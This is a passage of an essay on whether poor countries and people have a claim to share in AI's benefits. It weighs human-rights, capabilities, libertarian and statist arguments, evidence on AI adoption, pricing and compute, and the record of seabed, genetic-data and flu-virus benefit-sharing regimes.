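The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) sets out what Article 15 requires. Each state must use as much of its resources as it can to work towards fully realising the right. It must end discrimination immediately and give priority to core duties, which include ensuring access to the applications of science that are critical to health and other basic rights. The committee holds that people have a right to take part in science as well as to use its products. It rejects the advice that poor countries should concentrate on applied science, because following it widens the gap in knowledge and power between states. On this reading, cheap subscriptions to a foreign chatbot would only partly fulfil the right.

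States also have duties beyond their borders. Rich states should help pay for scientific education and research in developing countries, and they should regulate the multinational companies they control. The committee allows limits on the right, but only by law, for the general welfare, and by the least restrictive means that would work. A state that had ratified the covenant and banned exports of AI chips would therefore have to show that no less restrictive measure would work.

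Such readings carry limited weight. Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that the general comment does not bind states and that the right to science remains neglected. The committee itself says that science is among the parts of the covenant that governments address least in their reports.

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) declared development a human right. The right belongs to "every human person and all peoples", who may take part in development, contribute to it and enjoy it. Under the declaration, each state must pursue the well-being of its whole population and distribute the benefits fairly. States must also cooperate to remove obstacles to development and draw up international development policies. Subedi reports in *Declaration on the Right to Development* that 146 states voted in favour, eight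 abstained, and only the United States voted against. Subedi adds that the declaration is not legally binding and does not make clear what obligations follow from the right.

This vagueness has lasted forty years. Mussi (2026) writes in *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development* that even a 2025 study by UN experts set no minimum level of aid and did not clearly divide the responsibility among states. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights is the only treaty in force that recognises the right. UN negotiators finished a draft of a worldwide treaty in 2023, but Chile abstained because it wanted broader agreement and "total clarity" about the content of the right, according to its statement reproduced by Global Policy Forum. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, warns in its *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025) that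 AI could endanger the right as well as help to fulfil it. A poor country can cite these texts in a negotiation, but it cannot use them to make an American company share a model.

### From access to capability

Even if every government honoured these texts, some people could have access to AI and be no better off. The economist Amartya Sen has argued since the late 1970s that we should judge how well off people are by what they can do and be, which he calls their capabilities, and not just by what they have. A bicycle helps most people get around, but not someone who cannot use their legs. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, and argued that governments should bring everyone up to a threshold in each.

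Suppose two women get the same free AI app for medical advice. One reads English, owns a phone and lives near a clinic. The other speaks a language the model handles badly, borrows her husband's phone in the evenings, and lives a day's journey from a doctor. They have equal access, but the app does much more for the first woman's health. Giving the second woman the same capability would require improving the model in her language, getting her a phone and probably building a clinic. Much of this has little to do with AI, so someone who cares about capabilities may prefer to share money or build public services.

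The UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) applies the same standard to AI. It says AI should expand people's freedoms and capabilities, not simply automate tasks. UN News' *‘Alarming’ slowdown in human development* (2025) reports that the gap in human development between rich and poor countries had widened for four years in a row.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh come close to Sen when they require benefits that a person is "actually positioned to experience". But Sen also cares about choice. Someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who starves, but could have eaten. If a village could use good AI tutors but preferred human teachers, Sen would see no failure, whereas someone who insisted on material benefit might think the village had still not received its due. Choice also depends on some control, and people have less of it when a foreign supplier can end the service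 at will. Nussbaum's version has the same limit as the human-rights argument, since a government has met her standard once everyone reaches the threshold.

### Nozick and the inventor's entitlement

Nozick would deny that the inventor owes the village anything. In his theory, a person is entitled to what they acquired without wronging anyone, or received from a willing owner. Whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about, not on how equal it is. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. Nozick argues that this result is just because everyone chose to pay.

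An AI company can make the same argument. Investors risked their own money, engineers accepted their salaries, and customers pay $20 a month because they want the product. None of these transactions gave a stranger in another country a right to the proceeds. On this view, a government that takes some of the proceeds makes people work for purposes they did not choose, and Nozick put taxes on earnings on a par with forced labour.

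He accepted that owners must not leave others worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned. But a researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals passes this test whatever price he charges, because the drug would not exist without him. A farmer in Malawi who cannot afford a frontier model is no worse off than if nobody had built it. Some libertarians would also reject the idea that birth is a matter of luck which others should correct. The Mises Review's *Indifference to the World* (2005) dismisses as unfounded the premise that people do not deserve to gain more from their superior talents.

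Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that owning a thing differs from owning yourself. If a company owns a model, everyone else has a duty to leave it alone. Defenders of exclusive ownership have to explain how the company's work could create that duty for people who never agreed to it, especially when other people's work also went into the model.

Nozick's theory also supports more claims by outsiders than it first appears to. He suggested that a patent should last only about as long as others would have needed to make the same invention, which could mean very short patents in AI, where rivals often catch up within months. He also supported compensation for people whom others expose to serious risk, and redress for past injustice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention both as further grounds for sharing. If frontier AI endangers everyone, its makers may owe something even to the farmer in Malawi. But these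 payments would be for particular wrongs, so someone who accepts Nozick's premises can still deny that people have a general claim to benefit.

### Nagel and the limits of the state

Many people who reject Nozick and support taxing AI fortunes at home still doubt that they owe foreigners the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* traces the modern debate to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls held that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members, but he did not apply this rule globally.

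Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, defends that limit. A state forces its citizens to obey laws made in their name, so they are in a sense joint authors of those laws and can demand a justification for the inequalities the laws produce. No world government acts in everyone's name. Global institutions rest on bargains between states, each of which looks after its own people. On this view, if AI makes a few Americans immensely rich, an American warehouse worker can complain of injustice, but a Bolivian in the same job cannot, as long as she has enough to live on.

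This explains why many people think they owe more to fellow citizens than to strangers, but it does not excuse indifference to strangers. Nagel believes that everyone owes some help to people who face starvation or easily preventable disease, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote him on this to support their human-rights argument. But if he is right, their arguments from birthplace and the world economy fail, and much of what remains of the claim covers only basic needs.

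Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, reply that there are duties between full equality and emergency relief. A poor country cannot realistically stay outside the World Trade Organization, so the organisation has to give real weight to the interests of that country's people, even though it is not a state. For example, TRIPS requires most of the organisation's members to protect foreign companies' patents and copyrights. When a Bolivian court stops a local firm from copying American software, Bolivia uses force against its own citizens for the benefit of a foreign company. Those citizens can reasonably ask what they get in return. They may not be able to demand as much as Americans can, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh claim only that everyone should get something significant. Cohen and Sabel's middle position allows for this claim.

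### Would a duty to share weaken innovation?

A poor country could have a valid claim and still lose by pressing it. Suppose a company can spend $10 billion on a model that has a one-in-four chance of bringing in $50 billion. The expected revenue is $12.5 billion, so the project is worth trying. If the company had to give away 30 per cent of its revenue, the expected figure would fall to $8.75 billion, which is less than the model would cost. The company would do better not to build it, and there would be no model to share. The people who lost most might be those with the strongest claim, such as patients with a disease the model would have helped to cure.

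Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think inventors should get a fair return, both because they have earned it and because science would suffer without it. But they also think well-designed institutions can reward inventors and spread the benefits. A company loses little by charging less in countries where hardly anyone could pay the full price. Governments can also offer what the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights calls market entry rewards, which pay for successful research without tying the payment to sales. The committee adds that companies neglect some diseases because treating them is not profitable, so strong property rights alone do not produce everything people need.

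In the example, the company would still go ahead if it had to give away 10 per cent, because its expected revenue would be $11.25 billion. The worry about innovation is therefore a reason to limit how much companies must share, and to announce the duty before they invest so that they can plan for it. It does not show that they owe nothing.

### What contributors of data and labour can claim

A worker in Nairobi who labels violent text so that a model can learn to avoid it has a different kind of claim. She helped to make the product, so she could ask for a return even if she were rich. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh include this kind of claim in their argument about the tree of knowledge. They hold that everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get something back, and they mention miners, teachers and transport workers among the contributors to AI. Companies already pay wages and taxes, but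 Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these repay people fairly.

Writers and artists can also appeal to Article 15 of the covenant, which protects authors' material interests in their work. The *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study* (2025), by IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice, treats this protection as one of two questions that dominate debate about AI and cultural rights. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says that indigenous peoples can collectively hold such interests in their knowledge, and that others need their consent to use it.

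A claim based on fair exchange covers different people from a universal claim. A novelist in Toronto whose books went into the training data has a claim, and so does the worker in Nairobi. A farmer in Niger who has never been online has contributed no posts or photographs. If companies paid for data in proportion to how much each person supplied, much of the money would probably go to rich countries.

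The amounts could also be very small. If a company set aside $2 billion a year for 2 billion people whose writing it had used, each would get a dollar a year. A model would be almost the same without any one person's posts, so individuals have little bargaining power unless they act together. The worker in Nairobi has a more definite claim, because her employer knows how many hours she worked. But once she has been paid fairly, her work gives her no claim to more if the company later becomes enormously rich.

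Gabriel and Kasirzadeh try to derive a universal claim to AI's benefits from fair exchange. They argue that almost everyone contributes to the world's knowledge in some way and nobody can trace who contributed what, so the best practical course is to benefit everyone. They concede that this argument may not cover fishers, young children or remote islanders without another premise, such as that the earth's natural resources belong to everyone.

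The difficulty of measuring contributions is a good reason to make rough payments to large groups, but not to pay people who clearly contributed nothing or to treat a worker whose hours are on a payroll like everyone else. The farmer in Niger has a stronger claim based on need or the luck of his birthplace than on contribution. The worker in Nairobi can make both kinds of claim, and a company that gave everyone in Kenya free access to its model would still owe her any unpaid wages.

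## Would markets spread the benefits anyway?

Markets might spread AI without government help, because companies want more customers, software costs little to copy, and prices have fallen quickly. If so, the farmer in Niger would hardly need a moral claim to AI, and a government that paid to spread it might be paying for something people would soon get anyway. Dennis and colleagues list this redundancy objection first among the problems facing benefit-sharing, and they accept much of it. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times.

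How far the objection succeeds depends on which gap between rich and poor countries is meant. People in poor countries may use AI less, be less able to build it, or receive less of the income from it. A country can do well on one measure and badly on another. American companies build most of the leading models, but Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the United States only 21st for use, behind Hungary and Taiwan. The Philippines could use more AI every year while its call centres lose contracts to it.

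### How many people use AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It adjusts anonymised data from its own software for differences in devices, operating systems, internet access and population. The September 2026 edition covered 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The second-quarter figures below come from a Chinese news report on that edition, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

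| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap that Microsoft calls a widening divide has grown in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. We would expect the gap in points to widen at this stage even if poor countries were following the same path a few years late. On an S-shaped curve like the one Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, adoption speeds up until about halfway, so those who start first pull further ahead before the others catch up. The South gained about three points in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, it would take another four years to reach the North's present level.

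Internet access explains part of the difference. Microsoft cites 2024 figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, showing that 90.1 per cent of people in the North were online, compared with 65.7 per cent in the South. If the South had matched the North's level of access, and the newly connected had taken up AI as readily as people already online, AI use there would have been about 21 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 instead of 15.4 per cent, closing nearly half the gap. This estimate is probably too high, because people without a connection tend to be poorer and have less schooling.

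Some of the best evidence that markets spread the benefits comes from Asia. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 31 per cent in Laos and 25 per cent in Cambodia. Microsoft thinks better performance in local languages was a main cause of Asia's growth. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70 per cent in English on a broad test of knowledge and only 50 per cent in Japanese. Two years later GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English on a harder version of the test. Japan is a large, rich market, so companies had a strong reason to improve performance in Japanese. They have much less reason to do the same for languages whose speakers are few or poor.

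### Arriving sooner, used less

AI has arrived faster than earlier technologies. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But they hold about three-quarters of the world's people, so this was less than their share of the population, and the figure excludes the poorest countries.

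Getting a technology early may not be worth much on its own. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies over two centuries. They measured how long each technology took to reach a country and how intensively people there eventually used it. The delays in poor countries had shrunk towards those in rich ones, but the gap in intensity had grown. In terms of Griliches's curve, poor countries now start sooner but level off lower. A poor country might get its first telephones only a few years after a rich one and still have very few per person decades later. In their model, the changes in delay and intensity together account for most of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820.

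Microsoft's measure cannot show whether AI is going the same way, because it counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who works with one all day. The World Bank's evidence on firms is more useful. By one measure, companies in developing countries have caught up with American ones in adopting AI, but by others they still lag, and the gap is wider for complex uses and for small firms. A shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements has adopted AI, but it will gain much less than a factory that reorganises its purchasing around AI.

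AI tools may also suit local conditions poorly where people do adopt them. The World Bank describes one in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because its training data reflected medical practice in rich countries. Many people in developing countries have a basic mobile phone but no smartphone, so a service for them may have to work through voice calls. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools have no reliable electricity and nearly nine in ten 10-year-olds cannot read a simple text, problems that AI companies will not fix by cutting their prices.

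### The price of a million tokens

The redundancy objection is strongest on price. Companies that sell access to models through an API bill by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues calculated that "moderate" use of a leading model, meaning a million tokens sent to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a million received back, cost about $18. That was roughly 9 per cent of monthly GDP per head in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia.

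By the autumn of 2025, the answer depended on which model a customer wanted. Anthropic charged the same $18 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, so customers who always wanted the newest Sonnet had saved nothing. But OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a small model released in August, beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model that January, on most standard tests. It cost $2.25 for the same number of tokens, an eighth of the price. With the same incomes, that is about 1 per cent of monthly GDP per head in India and 2 per cent in Ethiopia.

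The number of tokens matters as much as the price. If a question and its answer take 500 tokens each, a million tokens each way covers 2,000 exchanges a month, or more than 60 a day. A teacher in Ethiopia asking five questions a day would have paid $1.35 a month even at the January 2025 price, and could probably have managed with a free chatbot. An AI agent, which plans and carries out a long task by itself, can use a million tokens on one job. A software firm in Addis Ababa that relies on agents pays as much for them as a competitor in Texas, usually out of much lower revenue.

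Cheap access may not last either. Dennis and colleagues suggest that companies may be keeping prices low to win users before they try to make a profit. If so, customers in poor countries are receiving a subsidy that the companies could withdraw. Free use is also limited. In January 2025 Google let developers send Gemini 1.5 Pro 50 free requests a day, enough to test an app but not to run one.

Open-weight models offer some protection, because customers can switch to a downloaded copy if a provider raises its prices. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and by late 2026 the lag was a matter of months. A lag of a few months matters little to a clinic that translates leaflets, but more to a firm whose rivals use the newest model. Anyone who downloads a model also has to pay for the chips that run it. The World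 Bank also warns that the share of notable new models released openly has fallen steadily since 2020. Companies may decide they earn more by keeping their weights private, and governments may restrict releases for security reasons, so poor countries cannot count on this supply.

### Who can build it

Countries differ far more in their ability to build AI than in their use of it, and there is little sign that markets are closing this gap. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) reports that only 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI, and that Africa and Latin America together have 3 per cent of the world's AI compute. New construction is likely to keep compute concentrated, since about 75 per cent of the 23 gigawatts of data-centre capacity being built in September 2025 was in the United States. Investors put data centres where they find power, customers and other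 data centres, so places that already have them tend to get more.

Brookings also cites the International Monetary Fund's index of how ready countries are for AI. It combines digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation into a score from 0 to 1. Advanced economies average 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. The index measures preparation rather than results, so a country with a low score could still find good uses for AI. But a company choosing where to open a laboratory would look at much the same factors.

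Developers can do much useful work that goes beyond using a finished product but costs far less than building a frontier model. Developers in South-East Asia and Latin America have adapted open models to make SEA-LION and Latam-GPT, which work better in their regions' languages. The World Bank recommends that developing countries adopt AI first, then adapt it, and try to advance the frontier only later. It finds that AI-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is only slightly lower in middle-income countries than in rich ones, which suggests that programming skill has spread much further than chips have.

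David Grigorian similarly argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Center for Global Development, November 2026) that these countries should stay out of the AI race and focus on adoption, by governing better and making it easier for businesses to use AI productively. Many of their governments already have high public debt, and they often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy poorly.

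This is sensible advice for a finance minister with $60 million to spend and a large debt. But the reforms Grigorian wants are work for governments, so the advice doesn't support leaving everything to the market. Of the world's 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026, according to the World Bank. The argument also doesn't rule out accepting a data centre that somebody else pays for, though poor countries would need to check who pays for the electricity. A country that only adopts AI will depend on foreign suppliers, but Grigorian's point is that many governments can't afford to avoid that on their own.

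### Who gets the income

Suppose an American bank pays a call centre in Manila $2 million a year, then replaces it with a Californian company's AI service for $500,000 a year. The bank saves $1.5 million a year, the Californian company gains $500,000 in annual sales, and the call centre loses $2 million in annual revenue. If the call centre's former workers then start using a free chatbot, the Philippines will rise in Microsoft's table of AI use despite the lost income.

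In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz fear that AI could reverse much of what developing countries have gained from joining the world economy. Over the past half-century, many poor countries grew by selling labour-intensive goods and services, because their workers were cheap to hire. That advantage shrinks if machines can do the work for less. Digital markets also tend to have a few big winners, most of them in rich countries.

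The Center for Global Development cites estimates that automation could remove as many as 60 per cent of jobs in Bangladesh's garment industry by 2030, and warns that AI also threatens call centres and IT services. The United Nations University's *Algorithm Divide* describes the old route to growth through trade as collapsing, possibly permanently. Evidence so far is less alarming. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) reports that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of existing jobs in developing countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in rich countries. It could make people noticeably more productive in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries, not far below the 18.7 per cent in rich ones.

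These estimates don't contradict the one for Bangladesh, since generative AI does tasks such as writing and answering questions, not sewing. They also reflect the work people do now. Fewer jobs are at risk where most people farm or trade on the street, but those workers also have less to gain from software. The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing countries than in rich ones if current patterns of use continue. But it also finds that employment in developing countries has risen in the sectors most exposed to AI, and that their exports of AI-related goods and services are growing. This is evidence against a general collapse, at least for now. However, South Asian firms with close ties to foreign markets are already affected, and Korinek and Stiglitz would worry about these firms first.

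Where jobs are lost may matter more than how many are lost. When AI replaces a clerk in Ohio, the loss and most of the gain stay in the United States, which can tax the winners and help the clerk. If the clerk is in Manila, the winners may be in California, and the Philippine government cannot easily tax them. Losing the 14.2 per cent of jobs at risk in rich countries could therefore do less lasting harm than losing a smaller share in a country that depends on exporting services.

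AI could also plausibly help poor countries catch up with rich ones. Poor countries are short of doctors, engineers and agricultural advisers, and training them takes a generation. If AI can supply some of that expertise cheaply, the countries with the worst shortages have the most to gain. In the Indian state of Telangana, an AI weather forecast helped some farmers save as much as $560 each. But better information raises farmers' incomes only if they can act on it. A farmer who learns from a chatbot which fertiliser to use still has to borrow the money to buy it and find a market for the larger crop.

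Most official forecasts lean towards wider gaps between countries. A UN panel warned in July 2026 that the fast but uneven spread of AI may worsen global inequality (Irish Examiner, *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence as Economic Infrastructure* cites UN Development Programme projections in which the income gap between early and late adopters grows. The World Bank is more hopeful but also thinks gaps between countries could widen unless governments act. Nobody has yet observed this widening in national incomes, and the technology is changing too quickly for anyone to be confident about the size of the effect.

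The redundancy objection is therefore much stronger against some kinds of benefit-sharing than others. If the low-income country spent its $60 million on chatbot subscriptions, and free versions reached the same standard a year later, the money would have bought a one-year head start, mostly for people who already had a phone and a connection. If the country spent the money on rural power lines, or on a model for a language with few paying customers, it would get something that companies have little reason to provide soon. Cheaper subscriptions would also not replace the $2 million that Manila lost. A donor who cared about that loss would have to send money or help the city find something else to sell.

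## What did earlier benefit-sharing treaties deliver?

For more than forty years, governments have been writing rules to send money to poorer countries when companies profit from seabed minerals, genetic material or viruses. The results vary. The seabed rules have yet to produce a royalty. A fund for genetic data had collected $7,085 by October 2026. A framework for sharing flu viruses, which is not a treaty, has brought in about $28 million in a typical year. It did better largely because the companies that pay keep needing something that other countries could withhold.

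### The deep seabed

In 1982, fifteen years after Pardo's speech, governments adopted the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Part XI makes the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and puts the International Seabed Authority in charge of them. A company needs the sponsorship of a member state and a contract with the Authority before it can explore or mine there.

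Under the original bargain, an applicant had to find an area big enough for two mines. The Authority would give it one half and reserve the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would own. The applicant did not know which half it would get, so it had reason to propose two equally rich ones.

Member states promised to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. Mining companies had to promise to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms whenever it could not buy the equivalent on the open market. Developing countries that mined a reserved area could invoke the same promise. Under Part XI, suppliers could not refuse to sell in these cases, whereas UNCTAD's draft code, which governments were negotiating at the same time, dealt mostly with the terms of sales that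 suppliers chose to make.

Companies were to start paying royalties when production began. They could pay 5 per cent of the value of their metals for the first ten years and 12 per cent afterwards, or a lower percentage plus a share of their profits. Under the first option, a mine that sold $1 billion of metal a year would have paid $50 million a year at first and $120 million later. Even the larger sum would have been less than two cents for each person in the developing world, so only a great many mines would have made much difference.

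In July 1982 President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, partly because it would force companies to sell private technology. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. The duty to sell mining technology was of little use because many of the companies that owned the technology came from countries outside the treaty. Metal prices also stayed too low to make seabed mining urgent.

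Governments rewrote the terms in 1994 to bring the rich countries in. They cancelled the duty to sell technology, so the Enterprise would have to buy it on the open market or get it through joint ventures, and the Authority could only ask companies and their governments to help. Members no longer had to finance the first mine. Governments also dropped the fixed royalty rates and agreed that payments should be in line with those for mining on land. Germany, France, Japan and Britain all joined within three years. The United States got most of what it wanted and signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention.

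The Authority now has 171 member states plus the European Union, according to RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). It has never authorised commercial mining, so it has collected no royalties. Pardo had hoped that by 1975 the agency would have $5 billion a year for poor countries. Members are still negotiating the rules for commercial mining, and the talks will continue into 2027. RIFS describes the Enterprise as "still in development", 44 years after governments first agreed to create it.

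Members of the International Seabed Authority have not settled how mining companies would pay it. The payment system was on the agenda again in July 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 16 July 2026*, 2026). Earlier that year, members had agreed in principle on an "Equalization Mechanism", according to Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations*. Under it, a contractor that pays little tax at home would pay the Authority more, so that it has no advantage over mines on land. Governments are supposed to review the whole regime every five years, but had completed only one review in 30 years, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–25 July 2025* (2025).

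Developing countries have received some training places from companies with exploration contracts, and they have the reserved areas, but few of them can afford to explore the ocean floor. Nauru and Tonga sponsor the contractors NORI and TOML in reserved areas, but both contractors belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The two countries would earn fees if mining began but would be no closer to running a mine themselves, an outcome the 1982 rules on technology were meant to prevent.

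The Metals Company has since tried to bypass the Authority. In April 2025 its American subsidiary applied for permission to mine under a 1980 US law, and by October 2026 the United States had begun to license mining in the Pacific under that law (Mathlouthi, *The plume carries no flag*, 2026). NORI and TOML have meanwhile taken the Authority to court in the first contested case before the seabed chamber of the Law of the Sea tribunal, according to *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

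Mathlouthi argues that customary law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution from such mining, because the environmental duties can be separated from the agreement on who gets the minerals. If that is right, a country that stays outside the treaty must still prevent pollution but owes no royalties.

It is hard to say how well the royalty rules would have worked, because there has been no mining to tax. Costs, prices and environmental concerns have held mining back, and more than 40 governments oppose it in international waters, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Governments gave up compulsory technology transfer before anyone had used it, and the country they most wanted to bring in still did not join.

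### Plants, genes and data

Under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, a company that wants to collect a plant in Peru must first get Peru's consent and agree terms. What the company pays depends on that contract, and there is no central fund to collect the money. This worked badly when companies took samples home without asking, because Peru could not easily trace them. In the Nagoya Protocol, adopted in 2010 and in force since 2014, governments therefore promised to check that companies and laboratories on their own territory had obtained consent abroad. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and has not joined the protocol.

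Nobody keeps a total of what companies have paid under these contracts, but two cases from South Africa show how much the payments can depend on the product. In the first, a South African government laboratory patented the active ingredient in hoodia, a succulent the San people had long chewed to suppress hunger. The laboratory hadn't asked the San, but in 2003 it agreed to give them 6 per cent of any royalties. Pfizer and Unilever each tried to develop a diet product from the ingredient and gave up, so the San received a few early payments but no ongoing royalties.

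Benefit-sharing has worked better for rooibos tea. Since 2019, processors have had to pay the Khoi and San 1.5 per cent of the price farmers receive for the crop, and the first year's levy came to about 12 million rand, or roughly $700,000. Rooibos was already selling well, and farmers grow it commercially in only one part of South Africa, so processors could not avoid the levy by buying elsewhere.

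Genetic data is much easier to get elsewhere. Scientists read the order of the chemical letters in an organism's DNA and post the result, called digital sequence information, in free public databases. Anyone can download a sequence and make the gene in a laboratory without touching the plant or virus it came from. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine without a sample, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's sequence in January 2020. The Nagoya checks depend on a physical sample crossing a border with permission, and no sample had crossed a border in Moderna's case.

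AI developers obtain much of their training data in the same way. Once a Kenyan newspaper has put its archive online, a company can copy it without the newspaper noticing, and the newspaper cannot get it back. Tracing what each contributor added to a finished product is as hard for training data as for gene sequences.

The Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025, avoids this tracing problem by ignoring which sequence went into which product. It asks companies in industries that rely on sequence data to pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) calculates that Moderna would have owed $30 million on $30 billion of vaccine sales. The two rates produce the same amount for a company whose profit is a tenth of its revenue. A drug company with $10 billion in revenue and $4 billion in profit would owe $40 million based on profit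 or $10 million based on revenue, and would presumably choose the revenue rate. An AI company that was losing money would owe nothing under the profit rate, so a version of this formula for AI would need to require payment based on revenue.

The industries asked to pay already include some AI companies. According to an agency report in Lokmat Times, they cover technical services related to sequence data, "including artificial intelligence". Universities and public databases are exempt. Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund one year on* describes proposed thresholds that would also exempt small firms. A company should pay only if it meets two of the three: $20 million in assets, $50 million in turnover and $5 million in average profits.

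The fund's designers said it could receive $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026, it had received $7,085 (The Straits Times, *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*, 2026). Prozomix, a British firm, gave $5,000, the Belgian company E-BIOM gave $1,085, and the British start-up TierraViva AI gave $1,000. Two other companies had pledged another $3,571. In the letter announcing its gift, TierraViva AI (2025) said the company was too small to owe anything.

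The main reason is that companies do not have to pay. Under the UN decision that set up the fund, they "should" contribute, and it is up to governments to make them. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP, in an article published by The Straits Times, that no country has or is discussing a law that encourages payment. Companies can download the sequences for free whether or not they pay, so a drug company that volunteered $10 million would give an advantage to every competitor that didn't.

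Companies also say they want to know who will spend the money, and that they fear paying twice if a national government does not accept the fund's receipt as proof of payment. Guilherme Cintra of the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations says the fund overlaps with existing law and rests on wrong assumptions about how companies use the data. Governments could fix the reasonable worry about paying twice. But *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) found that the federation had lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the whole rationale for the fund, so that fix would probably not satisfy it.

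Governments discussed the subject again at a summit in Armenia in October 2026. The draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would keep the rates unchanged and set up a working group to report in 2028. It would also let the fund start spending before then if it reached $150 million, which would take about 35,000 years at the current rate of contributions. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts.

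The draft would also split the money equally between governments of developing countries and the needs of indigenous peoples and local communities. Of the governments' half, 70 per cent would be allocated by an index of biodiversity, 20 per cent would be divided equally, and 10 per cent would depend on how poor a country is. A poor country with few species would therefore receive relatively little.

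Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI thinks it is too early to call the fund a failure based on its income alone. It is less than two years old, and a law in one or two large markets could quickly change how much it receives. Until a government passes such a law, the fund is mainly a test of whether profitable companies will pay for data they can already copy for free, and almost none have.

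### Flu viruses and the next pandemic

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO). It had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to make a vaccine that few Indonesians could expect to get. Other countries were alarmed, because scientists need current samples to track a virus and prepare vaccines against it. After four years of talks, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011.

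Countries send flu viruses with pandemic potential to a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO. To receive these viruses, a vaccine maker must first sign a contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. These include donating at least 10 per cent of the vaccine it makes in a pandemic, reserving at least 10 per cent for WHO at an affordable price, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Through these contracts, WHO has secured a claim to hundreds of millions of doses.

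Companies that use the laboratory network also together pay about $28 million a year, half of what the network cost to run when governments set the figure. WHO has collected well over $200 million since 2012 and spends most of it helping poorer countries detect and prepare for flu. The framework is only a resolution of WHO's members, but the contracts legally bind the companies that sign them.

The vaccine commitments have never been tested, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. The framework did not cover Covid. Chinese scientists published that virus's sequence without conditions, and vaccine makers owed nothing to the countries that shared samples and data. Rich countries bought most of the early doses. Wiaterek and Snoeij cite pandemic products as a case in which poorer countries usually share genetic resources without getting the resulting benefits.

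The flu contracts also have a gap similar to the Cali Fund's. A company becomes bound when it receives a physical virus from the network. If it can build the virus it needs from a published sequence, it may not have to sign anything.

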